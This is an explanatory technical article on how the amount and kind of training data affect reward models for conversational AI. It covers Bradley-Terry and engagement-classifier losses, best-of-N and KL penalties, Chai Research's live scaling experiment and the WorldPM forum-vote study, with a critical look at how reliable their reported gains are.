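# How the amount of training data affects reward models for conversational AI

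## What is a reward model, and what is it trained on?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a conversation and a chatbot's reply, and outputs a single number predicting how much people prefer that reply. Developers use these numbers to train the chatbot, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most people first encountered its results in ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer "post-training" process, which also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF is used for qualities a program can't easily check, such as tone or whether a reply is fun to read.

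Developers need a reward model because steering a chatbot requires scoring far more replies than people can judge. A team of annotators might manage tens of thousands of judgements, and the reward model has to generalize from those to the replies nobody judged. How well it does that depends a good deal on the amount and kind of data it was trained on.

### The training loop

The chatbot, which researchers call the policy, writes replies to prompts. People supply labels, either by judging the replies or by reacting to them as users. Developers train the reward model to predict those labels, then steer the policy towards replies that get high scores from the reward model.

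The classic example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank several replies to the same prompt, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and used the reward model's scores to tune the policy. Developers can repeat the process by having people rank the new policy's replies.

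Meta has run this loop on live products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 generations of a social chatbot, eight of which were released to users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team filtered and sampled the traffic, sent part of it to annotators, trained new reward models, tuned a new chatbot and tested it on randomly chosen users.

### Learning from comparisons

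A comparison records which of two replies to the same prompt a person preferred. To learn from it, the reward model needs a rule connecting its two scores to the person's choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives reply A a reward of 1.2 and reply B a reward of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time.

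Training then minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the annotator picked A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31 (all logarithms here are natural). If the annotator picked B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the correction to the two scores is nearly three times as large because the model had given B a lower probability.

Only the difference between rewards matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Researchers therefore usually shift the scores to a common zero before comparing reward models. Lambert describes the standard way to build the network, which is to take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number.

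The comparisons can come from votes on a public website instead of hired annotators. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) built about 15 million comparisons from the question-and-answer site StackExchange by sampling two answers to the same post and treating the one with more net votes as preferred.

### Learning from what users do

Comparisons are awkward to collect inside an ordinary chat app, where the user usually sees one reply at a time. What the app can record is what the user did next: wrote again, left, pressed retry, tapped a heart. A label read off such actions, without anyone asking the user for a judgement, is a behavioural label. It belongs to a single reply, so there is no pair to feed into the Bradley-Terry loss, and developers train a yes/no classifier instead. Let s be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and let u be the network's score for the reply:

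loss = −[s log σ(u) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u))]

A score of 1.2 means the classifier predicts a 77% chance that the user will write again. The loss is 0.26 if the user does and 1.46 if the user leaves. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, this score converts directly into a probability on its own.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes classifiers like this trained at Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters and AI friends. In the simplest scheme, a reply counts as engaging if the user sent at least one more message after it. In another, it counts as engaging unless the user asked for a replacement. Both are proxy signals, measurable stand-ins for the quality developers want, but people stop chatting for many reasons unrelated to the last reply.

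When two replies to the same prompt are compared, anything peculiar to that prompt or user cancels out. This doesn't happen with a classifier that scores single replies, so it can lower its loss by learning that people deep in a long conversation tend to keep going. That pattern is real but doesn't help in choosing between four candidate replies, so some of the data goes into predicting the user rather than the reply.

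Nie and colleagues used both kinds of training. A 70-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model, trained on annotators' choices, supplied the main reward. Classifiers, mostly with 8 billion parameters, predicted user signals such as a "love" reaction or a further message within ten minutes. The team gave the classifiers a supporting role because the user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

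### Two ways to use the scores

The simple way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which means drawing N replies from the policy, scoring them all, and showing the user the top one. The policy doesn't change. Irvine and colleagues mostly used N = 4, partly because doubling N doubles the compute needed for each reply the user sees.

Reinforcement learning does change the policy. Its weights shift, over many small updates, so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point, so the policy maximizes

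average reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL stands for KL divergence, a measure of how far the steered policy has moved from the policy it started as. To compute it, take replies written by the steered policy, find how much more probable each has become than under the original, and average the logarithm of that ratio. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of 0. A policy that has dropped half of its repertoire and become twice as likely to write everything else has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. The penalty is there because a reward model is only an approximation, and pushing a policy too hard towards its scores makes true quality stall or fall, which researchers call overoptimization.

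Best-of-N also moves the effective policy, since users see only the winners. The usual formula is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16. The growth is slow. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went as far as N = 60,000 and reached a KL divergence of only about 10.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large N gets, selection can at most pick the better output every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing. For chatbots the error is usually small, because any particular long reply is so improbable that the policy will rarely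 write it twice in N tries.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimize a model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement.

### What "amount of data" counts

If a reward model is said to have been trained on "a million examples", the examples could be comparisons, prompts, rows (single training examples as the network receives them), conversations, users or annotators. These counts can differ by orders of magnitude for the same dataset. At Chai, a row is one chatbot reply plus its conversation history, so a conversation with 20 replies becomes 20 rows that share most of their text.

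Take two datasets of 100 rows each, labelled by whether the user wrote again. One comes from five users who each received 20 replies before leaving. It holds 95 "continued" labels, 5 "left" labels and the tastes of five people. A classifier could be right 95% of the time on it by always predicting "continued". The other comes from 50 users who each left after two replies, and it splits 50–50 between the labels. Same number of rows, ten times as many people and ten times as many examples of the rarer event. (It has nothing to offer about the twentieth message, of course.)

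In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a classifier to predict heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users give to about 0.1% of messages. They built a training set of a million rows that included 100,000 Love reactions, because a random sample of traffic that size would have contained only around 1,000.

The number of comparisons can mislead in the same way. Someone who ranks K replies produces K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four replies and 36 for nine, so InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts could yield anywhere from about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. But comparisons from the same ranking are not independent: if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. A ranking of nine replies therefore carries at most 18.5 bits of information, while 36 separate yes/no choices can carry up to 36 bits. *Training language models to follow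 instructions with human feedback* reports that, because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when OpenAI's team shuffled all the comparisons into one pool. The team fixed this by keeping each prompt's comparisons together in one training step.

*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) compared collecting more prompts with ranking more replies per prompt, using an equal number of annotations, and found that more replies generally helped more. The experiment fine-tuned chatbots and graded them with automatic reward scores, so it is only weak evidence against the view that more prompts are always better for training reward models.

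Even fully independent comparisons differ in how informative they are. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses to choose which pairs to send to annotators. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison provides p(1 − p) units of information about the difference between the two replies' rewards, where p is the probability that people prefer the better reply. This is 0.25 when people are evenly split and 0.01 when 99% prefer the better reply, so the first comparison is about 25 times as informative.

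Xing (2026) points out in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that people may split 50–50 because two replies are about equally good, or because one contains a serious error that hardly anyone notices. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in reward. In Xing's analysis, the number of labels needed to tell which reply is better is inversely proportional to the square of the annotators' attention, so halving their attention quadruples the number needed. A near-even vote can therefore be the most informative kind of label or almost worthless, and the vote count alone is not enough to tell which.

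### Three measures of success

When researchers report that more data helped, they may mean any of three things.

The easiest measure of a reward model's quality is its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is how often it ranks responses as the person did in comparisons it wasn't trained on. (Some papers report the loss on those comparisons instead.) The highest achievable accuracy is well below 100% because people disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they judged independently, the best possible accuracy at predicting one labeller's choice ranges from about 73% if the disagreement is concentrated in some pairs to about 84% if it is spread evenly over all of them. A reward model that levels off at 75% could therefore be close to the best possible accuracy or well below it.

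Benchmarks are shared test sets for comparing reward models from different teams. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other skills. On most of them, the reward model must pick the one good reply out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

Developers ultimately care about the quality of the resulting chatbot, which a reward model's benchmark score predicts unevenly. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the selected replies. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those with very low benchmark scores produced worse chatbots, but those scoring between about 50 and 68 produced roughly equal ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different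 lines of fine-tuning, even though both lines started from the same base model, Meta's Llama 3.1. Reward models built on Meta's Instruct version, including some with top benchmark scores, often failed to improve a policy from the Tulu 3 line.

*R-Align* (2026) also found that, for reward models that write out a rationale with their verdict, the accuracy of the verdicts only weakly predicted how good the trained policy would be. Even the best-of-N result may not hold for every benchmark. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which concerns individual users' tastes, reward models' rankings on two benchmarks were almost unrelated to their best-of-N results (a rank correlation of 0.09), and the correlation for the paper's own benchmark was only 0.26.

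Researchers can measure the quality of the chatbot itself by asking people, which is expensive, or by using a stronger reward model as a stand-in for human preference, as Gao and colleagues did. The stronger model's score is called the gold reward. Companies with a live product can also run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares what they do. Irvine and colleagues tested chatbots with and without a reward model, usually for about twelve hours, and compared mean conversation length, the average number of user messages per session. For the most promising versions, they also measured retention, the share of users who come back a given number of days after their first conversation. This required groups of at least 10,000 new users and took thirty days.

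## What happened to a live chatbot as its reward model saw more user data?

Users held longer conversations with Chai's chatbot when its reward model was trained on more data. Irvine and colleagues varied the training set from 62,000 to 24 million rows and found that each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in mean conversation length. The gain had not levelled off at 24 million rows. The evidence that more data helped is convincing, but the exact size of the effect is much less certain because the team pooled separate live tests and changed the reward model's input partway through.

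### How the experiment worked

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, which the team fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Fine-tuning on standard dialogue data had made its replies bland. The reward models were versions of GPT-2, an older language model, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The team used best-of-N with N = 4, so the reward model could affect users only by choosing among four candidate replies.

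The training data consisted of 50 million partial conversations from the app. Each ended in a chatbot reply and came with a record of how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user asked for a different reply, and any star rating.

This kind of data accumulates quickly. In a companion blog post, Chai Research said the app served over 70 million replies a day, and that users retried about 20% of them, edited 3% and rated 1%. At that rate, the app would serve 24 million replies, the number of rows in the largest training set, in about eight hours.

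The live tests included both new and existing users, and ran longer than the usual twelve hours if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. The team excluded conversations of more than 100 messages when calculating mean conversation length. Half of the 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022 lasted ten messages or fewer, but 0.1% ran past 5,000, and a few of those could distort any comparison.

If a better chatbot extends a conversation from 90 messages to 110, the cut-off removes that conversation from the average, which shrinks the measured gain. Chai also limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day. Both limits probably make the reported gains smaller than the real ones.

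### Turning behaviour into labels

Irvine and colleagues tried three rules for deciding whether a reply was engaging (label 1) or not (label 0).

The continuation rule looks at how many messages the user sent after the reply. In a conversation with n chatbot replies, reply number i gets

label = 1 if n − i ≥ K, and 0 otherwise

where K is the number of further user messages required. Take a conversation with ten replies. With K = 1, the first nine get a 1 and the tenth, after which the user left, gets a 0. With K = 2, the last two replies both get a 0. (The formula printed in the paper accidentally puts reply n − K + 1 in both classes. The version here follows the authors' description in words.)

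Under the retry rule, a reply gets a 0 if the user asked the app to regenerate it, and a 1 otherwise. The star rule applies only to replies that users rated, and gives a 1 to any reply that meets a minimum star rating. The team tried minimums of two, three and four stars out of four. It also built a combined label, which is 1 only if the conversation continued and the user didn't press retry.

All of these labels are unbalanced. With about 11 replies per conversation, the continuation rule with K = 1 produces one 0 for every ten 1s, so a training set of 62,000 rows contains only about 5,600 endings. Many of those endings had nothing to do with the last reply, which probably explains why a reward model needs so many rows before it learns much. Star ratings are rarer and even more unbalanced. Users gave four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated and one star to 1.6%.

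### The scaling curve

The main series used continuation labels with K = 1. Irvine and colleagues fitted this line to the results:

gain in mean conversation length (%) = 11.4 × log10(rows) − 50.3

At 62,000 rows, log10(rows) is 4.79, so the line gives a gain of about 4% over the chatbot with no reward model. At 24 million rows, log10(rows) is 7.38 and the line gives about 34%.

The reported gain at 24 million rows was 50%, though, not 34%. Most of the difference comes from a change at 8 million rows, when the team switched the reward model's input from the last three exchanges between user and chatbot to the last 256 tokens (word fragments) of the conversation. The team gave this change its own term in the fit, worth about 14 points, which brings the total to 48%. Quoting "50% from more data" therefore overstates the effect, since only about 34 of those points come from enlarging the dataset.

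The trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain takes more data than the last. Doubling the dataset adds about 3.4 points, whatever its starting size. A tenfold increase has a predicted gain of 11.4 points, which takes 558,000 extra rows when starting from 62,000 but 21.6 million when starting from 2.4 million. Chai could collect this much data because its users produced the labels for free. A team paying annotators for each judgement would have to stop much earlier.

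The line can't hold for every amount of training data. Below about 26,000 rows it predicts shorter conversations, but a reward model that had learned nothing would pick one of the four candidate replies at random and leave conversation length unchanged. The line must also flatten with enough data, since even a perfect reward model can only choose the best of the four replies it gets. The team saw no sign of flattening by 24 million rows.

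A second series used retry labels:

| Rows with retry labels | Gain in mean conversation length |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million | +8.6 ± 1.4% |
| 3 million | +9.0 ± 1.4% |
| 6 million | +16.0 ± 1.5% |
| 12 million | +20.6 ± 1.5% |

A line through these four results rises by about 14 points per tenfold increase in data, slightly steeper than the line for the continuation series. But the first doubling added almost nothing and the second added seven points, so the difference between the two slopes doesn't mean much.

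In one respect the retry series is the better evidence, because the team judged the reward models by conversation length and the retry label makes no reference to length. Conversations still got longer as the retry data grew, which suggests that more data taught the reward model something about the replies themselves. A reward model trained on continuation labels learns to predict whether a conversation will go on, which is close to what the team measured. This helps to explain why continuation labels gave a gain of 50.9% at 12 million rows, against 20.6% for retries.

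Both series measured only conversation length. The team also ran a thirty-day retention test, but it compared labels rather than dataset sizes, and the label that lengthened conversations most was not the one that brought back the most users. These results therefore don't show how much a tenfold increase in data would raise retention.

### More data or a bigger reward model?

Irvine and colleagues also varied the size of the reward model while holding the data at 12 million rows, this time using the combined label. Conversation length rose by 28.0% with the 124-million-parameter model, 29.7% with 355 million, 33.0% with 774 million and 32.8% with 1.5 billion. This is about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, and they concluded that increasing the data tenfold is more than twice as effective as making the reward model ten times larger.

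This is probably right for models of this kind, but the evidence for the two slopes is unequal. The model sizes span a factor of 12, and the datasets span a factor of nearly 400. The size slope comes from a single live test with all four reward models running at once, whereas the data slope comes from several tests. The two comparisons also used different labels. The two largest models tied, so the 5 points may already be too high at the top of the size range.

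Costs also support the paper's conclusion. A company pays for extra training data once, when it trains the reward model, but a bigger reward model adds to the cost of every message because it has to score four candidate replies each time a user writes.

The team measured several other changes, which help to put the 11.4 points in proportion:

| Change | Effect on mean conversation length |
|---|---|
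| Ten times more training rows | +11.4 ± 1.0 points |
| Ten times more parameters in the reward model | +5.0 ± 1.1 points |
| Reward model reads 256 tokens instead of 128 | +2.7 ± 1.3% |
| Reward model reads 512 tokens instead of 256 | −0.1 ± 1.3% |
| 8 candidate replies instead of 4 | +6.9 ± 1.3% |
| 16 candidate replies instead of 4 | +13.6% |
| A different fine-tuned GPT-J (Pygmalion), no reward model | +16.4 ± 2.7% |

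Generating more candidate replies was the easiest way to improve results with an existing reward model. Based on the fitted line, going from four candidates to eight helped about as much as quadrupling the data would, but it doubled the compute per reply. The gain grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates, up to 16. According to Chai Research, generating 32 made the app too slow to test that setting.

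The cut-off K mattered less. The team tried values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and 2 worked best.

Replacing Chai's chatbot with Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J that other developers had fine-tuned, lengthened conversations more than a tenfold increase in data would. The reward model lengthened conversations with Chai's own chatbot by about 37%. Combining Pygmalion with the reward model made conversations 54% longer than with Chai's chatbot alone, almost equal to the sum of the two separate gains. Both chatbots started from GPT-J, so this is a fairly easy test of whether a reward model works with a new chatbot.

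The reward model's starting point also made a large difference. RoBERTa, another family of pretrained language models, did badly. A RoBERTa model with 125 million parameters gained 0.8% from 165,000 rows, while a GPT-2 model of nearly the same size gained 8.8% from only 125,000 rows. On the fitted line, making up that gap would take about five times as much data. One possible reason is that GPT-2 and GPT-J share a basic architecture. This idea appears in the paper only as a drafting note left in the text: "can add a line here discussing hypothesis why (same base architecture)".

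### How reliable is the slope?

That note is one of several signs that Irvine and colleagues released an unfinished draft. The improvement from K = 2 and the margin of error for 16 candidates both appear as "X%". The table of retry results appears twice. Its caption attributes the results to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, but the RoBERTa comparison has the same caption and doesn't include that model, so it isn't clear which reward model produced the retry results. The abstract gives a gain of up to 70% in conversation length, but the text doesn't explain which version achieved it.

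The 14-point jump at 8 million rows is a bigger problem for the slope than the missing numbers. In the main text, Chai Research attributes the jump to the new input format alone, but in the caption of the scaling graph it attributes the jump to tuning "context and label", which suggests that K changed too. Neither change seems to have a large enough effect to explain the jump. In the separate test of context length, the best gain was 2.7%, and Chai Research describes the benefit of tuning either context length or K as very marginal.

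The old format can't have left the reward model short of text, either. Chai Research's *gpt2 xl retry and continue 12m reward model*, the public description of one of the trained reward models, gives a limit of 64 tokens per chatbot reply, so three exchanges could fill much of a 256-token window. If the new format added less than 14 points, the rest of the 14 came from the additional data or from differences between live tests, and the true slope isn't 11.4.

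The scaling graph combines three live tests run at different times. Because users change with the hour and the season, each reward model was compared only with a control group from the same test. This removes changes in the overall level of chattiness, but the benefit of a reward model can also vary with who is using the app, as the results show. The same 124-million-parameter reward model, with the same chatbot, gained 28.0% in one test and 36.9% in another. The stated uncertainty of ±1.0 on the slope is surely too small, because that 9-point difference is nearly as big as the effect of ten times more data and nearly three times the combined margin of error of the two tests.

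Still, variation of this size can't account for the whole curve. The fitted gain rises from 4% at 62,000 rows to 28% at 8 million, before the format change becomes a factor, and the retry series rises as well. More data did help, but it is much harder to tell whether each tenfold increase added 8 points or 15.

Rows from the same conversation also overlap heavily, so each may add less information than a row from a new conversation. At 11 replies per conversation, the full collection of 50 million rows comes from about 4.5 million conversations. Chai Research drew the 12 million rows for its published model at random from this collection. If the team built the scaling series in the same way, nearly every row in the smallest set came from a different conversation, while the largest set held about five rows from each conversation. In that case, the number of rows grew 387-fold, but the number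 of conversations grew only about 73-fold.

The live results came from new conversations, so this overlap doesn't inflate them, but it does change what the horizontal axis means. If the axis counted conversations instead of rows, a tenfold increase would correspond to about 16 points instead of 11.4, though this figure is rough because real conversations vary enormously in length. A developer with a million short conversations shouldn't expect the same benefit as one with a million rows from a few thousand very long conversations.

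### Has Chai extended the curve since?

The experiment is old for this field, and its models were small even then. GPT-J came out in 2021 and GPT-2 in 2019. Chai Research's *Strategic Round II* dates the launch of the best-of-4 reward model to March 2023 and the switch to a 13-billion-parameter chatbot to April. *CharacterFlywheel*, from Meta, used a main reward model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. Pretraining gives a model that size far more information about language and people. It might therefore need less user data to reach the same quality, or it might improve more with each additional row, but the Chai results can't show which.

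A later companion post by Chai Research describes the same straight-line relationship over a wider range, from about 10,000 examples to about 60 million, but gives no gain for any particular size. It also mentions a dataset of 170 million rows. ChaiML's *reward_models_100_170000000_cp_498032* (2023), a GPT-2 reward model uploaded in late March, appears from its name to have used all of them. The fitted line plus the 14 points for the format change would predict a gain of about 58% at that size, but Chai has not published a live result to check this against.

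*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, January 2024) reported on chatbots that chose their replies with reward models of the 2023 type. The experiment alternated between several chatbots within a conversation and did not vary the reward model's training data.

Chai was still using best-of-N about a year later. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, founder William Beauchamp said Chai generated 16 candidates for every reply. He explained that a reward model can begin with something as simple as predicting whether the user will respond, and gave the example of training it on 50 million messages, about the size of the 2023 collection. He also argued that performance in machine learning generally follows an S-curve and flattens near human level. If that applies here, the straight line of 2023 is the middle of the curve,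 and Chai has not yet reported a plateau.

The company's more recent scaling claims are about computing power. Chai Research's *AI Post Training*, a 2026 news page, announces continued improvement from using ten times more compute for reinforcement learning on a base model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It gives no figures for the improvement and no information on how much user data the reward model needed.

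## Which judgements improve with more preference data, and which do not?

Chai measured only how long people kept chatting, so we can't tell from its curve which qualities of a reply the reward model got better at judging. Researchers who train on comparisons can test each kind of judgement separately. With more data, reward models get steadily better at spotting flawed replies. They also get better at recognizing correct answers, but only large models improve reliably. In an experiment with 15 million pairs of forum answers, however, more data barely improved agreement with people's subjective preferences. This is a problem because developers most need reward models to judge taste and tone.

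### Early measurements

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, or about three points over the full eightfold increase. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy more, by about 1.8 points.

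A year later, *WebGPT* (2021), about an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, reported the reverse. Doubling the number of comparisons added 1.8 points, while doubling the reward model's size added only 0.4.

Anthropic's researchers fitted a formula to the same kind of data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn, and the reward models' accuracy roughly followed

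accuracy = 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. If it is natural, doubling the data adds 1.0 point and doubling the model adds 0.5. If it is base 10, both gains are less than half as large. Either way, a doubling of the data is worth about twice as much as a doubling of the model, which is close to the ratio in Chai's live tests.

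The formula didn't hold when Anthropic's researchers trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons. The learning curves changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, which the researchers suggested might be because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries. Whether to spend on data or on a bigger model therefore seems to depend on the task, and none of these ratios can be assumed to hold for a new one.

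On the more generous reading of Anthropic's formula, a 100-billion-parameter reward model that reaches 72% accuracy with 80,000 comparisons would need about 17 million to reach 80%.

Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches for its Llama 2 chatbot, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that reward model accuracy was still rising at the end. Meta's annotators also recorded how much better the chosen reply was. Where they called it "significantly better", the reward model for helpfulness agreed with them 80.7% of the time. Where the difference was negligible or they were unsure, it agreed 54.7% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was 63.2%, so a reward model can have a low average and still handle the clear cases well.

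These curves also come mostly from tests on the same kind of comparisons the reward models were trained on. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested more broadly, using four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and the general benchmark RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Larger training sets didn't always raise the RewardBench score and sometimes lowered it.

### Forum votes as free comparisons

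Few developers can pay for 17 million judgements, but people on public forums vote on each other's answers for free. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, built 5.8 million pairs from StackExchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. They added 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, each with a vandalized passage and its repaired version. They first trained reward models on all these pairs, then fine-tuned the models on a small number of comparisons for the task they cared about.

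With 500 pairs for the final task, the forum stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters and made no difference to smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the larger models still benefited, but less.

Forum data had drawbacks. When Askell and colleagues trained a model only to pick the winner of each forum pair, it did well on the final task at first but then fell behind a model that had skipped the forum stage. They suspected that it had learned to rely on trivial features such as length. The problem went away when they also trained the model to predict the text of the better answer, word by word. They also found that crude good/bad labels transferred better than the forum's ranking of answers, by 5 points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They attributed this to a model having to unlearn one community's ranking before it can learn another's.

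Wang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, took the idea much further with the 15 million StackExchange pairs of WorldPM. Before settling on StackExchange, they compared forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Training data | Chatbot Arena votes | Correct answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
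| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

(Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' replies. RM-Bench is a benchmark covering factual errors, code, mathematics and safety.)

With the amount of data held constant, the choice of forum changed the RewardBench score by 15 points. Subject matter made little difference, since a model trained only on mathematics questions predicted Arena votes as well as one trained on the whole site. The vote margin had no consistent effect. Training on pairs separated by one or two votes gave a lower RewardBench score than training on pairs separated by 11 or more (79.9 against 85.2), but a higher RM-Bench score (75.2 against 71.1).

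Quora's votes were more useful than the table suggests. When Wang and colleagues removed every Quora pair on which an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model disagreed with the voters, the RewardBench score rose from 69.0 to 85.4. The same filter made little difference for StackExchange. They decided against filtering because it passes the old reward model's preferences on to the new one.

They also argued that the discarded votes were genuine preferences, not noise. A model trained only on discarded pairs scored 20% or less on RewardBench, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned something consistent. This argument is weak because even random votes, once sorted by whether they contradict a reward model, would train a new model to contradict it too.

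### Three patterns in 15 million pairs

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They used each pair only once to train each model, so the curves show the effect of new data rather than repetition. They then measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets, none of which came from StackExchange.

They describe the curves that fell as power laws, a form familiar from research on training language models:

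loss = c × D^(−α)

Here D is the number of pairs, and c and α are constants. Every doubling of the data multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−α). The team didn't report a value for α, but if it were 0.05, a loss of 0.50 would fall to 0.48 after one doubling and to 0.35 after ten. A logarithmic trend like Chai's, with the same first step, would give 0.33 after ten doublings, so telling the two apart requires a very wide range of dataset sizes. In practice, "power law" means that the loss kept falling with each doubling, with no sign of a plateau.

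**Spotting flawed replies.** Three test sets contained replies with planted factual errors, polished but off-topic replies, and replies with subtle flaws designed to mislead a judge. The loss fell steadily with more preference data on all three sets, for all three model sizes. Failure to spot such flaws contributes to overoptimization, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it may come from too little training data.

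**Recognizing correct answers.** Six test sets covered coding, mathematics, factual knowledge and following instructions, which have definite right answers. Whether more preference data helped on these tests depended on the size of the model. The smallest model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one coding test and on following instructions, but got worse on harder tests, including one of graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

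A likely reason is that votes can't supply the knowledge needed to follow a proof or a program, so the underlying language model must already have it. The experiment tested only three model sizes, so it can't show where the threshold lies between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The threshold is probably lower now, because newer models contain more knowledge than Qwen2.5, which dates from 2024, at the same size.

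The last three test sets measured agreement with subjective preferences, using votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators (the HelpSteer2 dataset) and judgements by GPT-4. The loss on these sets soon levelled off or rose as the training data grew, and the largest model did no better than the middle-sized one.

Disagreement between people limits how accurately any reward model can predict Arena votes, but the forum-trained models hadn't reached that limit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from a general preference dataset predicted 65.5% of the votes correctly, compared with 62.8% for the one trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs. Reaching the limit also wouldn't make the loss rise.

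The largest model's training loss dropped suddenly at around 12.6 million pairs, just as its gradients (which set the size of the corrections to its weights) briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model learned a more general way to represent preferences. But this is one observation from one run, and a change in the mix of pairs at that point in the dataset could produce a similar drop. Telling these explanations apart would take a second run with the pairs in a different order.

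### How much does style explain?

Wang and colleagues attribute the flat subjective curves partly to style. They argue that more data made the reward models rely less on length and formatting, while many of the people and AI judges who produced the test labels still favoured long, heavily formatted replies.

The first half of this claim is well supported. The team split held-out StackExchange pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won, which were the majority, but on only 57% of the others. (Always picking the longer answer would score 100% and 0%, so the model had already learned more than that.) With more data, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

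Even so, the models' choices were still more closely tied to length than the voters' were. Length bias is an old problem in reward models. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

To test the second half of the explanation, the Qwen team used style control. They took the difference between two replies' rewards and added terms for the differences in length, lists, headers and bold text:

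adjusted difference = a × (reward difference) + b × (style differences)

They then chose the weights a and b that best fit the test labels. This gives every reward model the same chance to match the judges' style preferences, so the remaining differences between models should come from how well they score content.

Style control explains why the largest model had looked no better than the middle one. Once style was controlled for, the largest model outperformed the middle one, except on GPT-4's judgements. Style control also lowered the loss on Arena votes and GPT-4's judgements, and the reduction grew as training went on, as would be expected if the reward models were moving away from those judges' style preferences.

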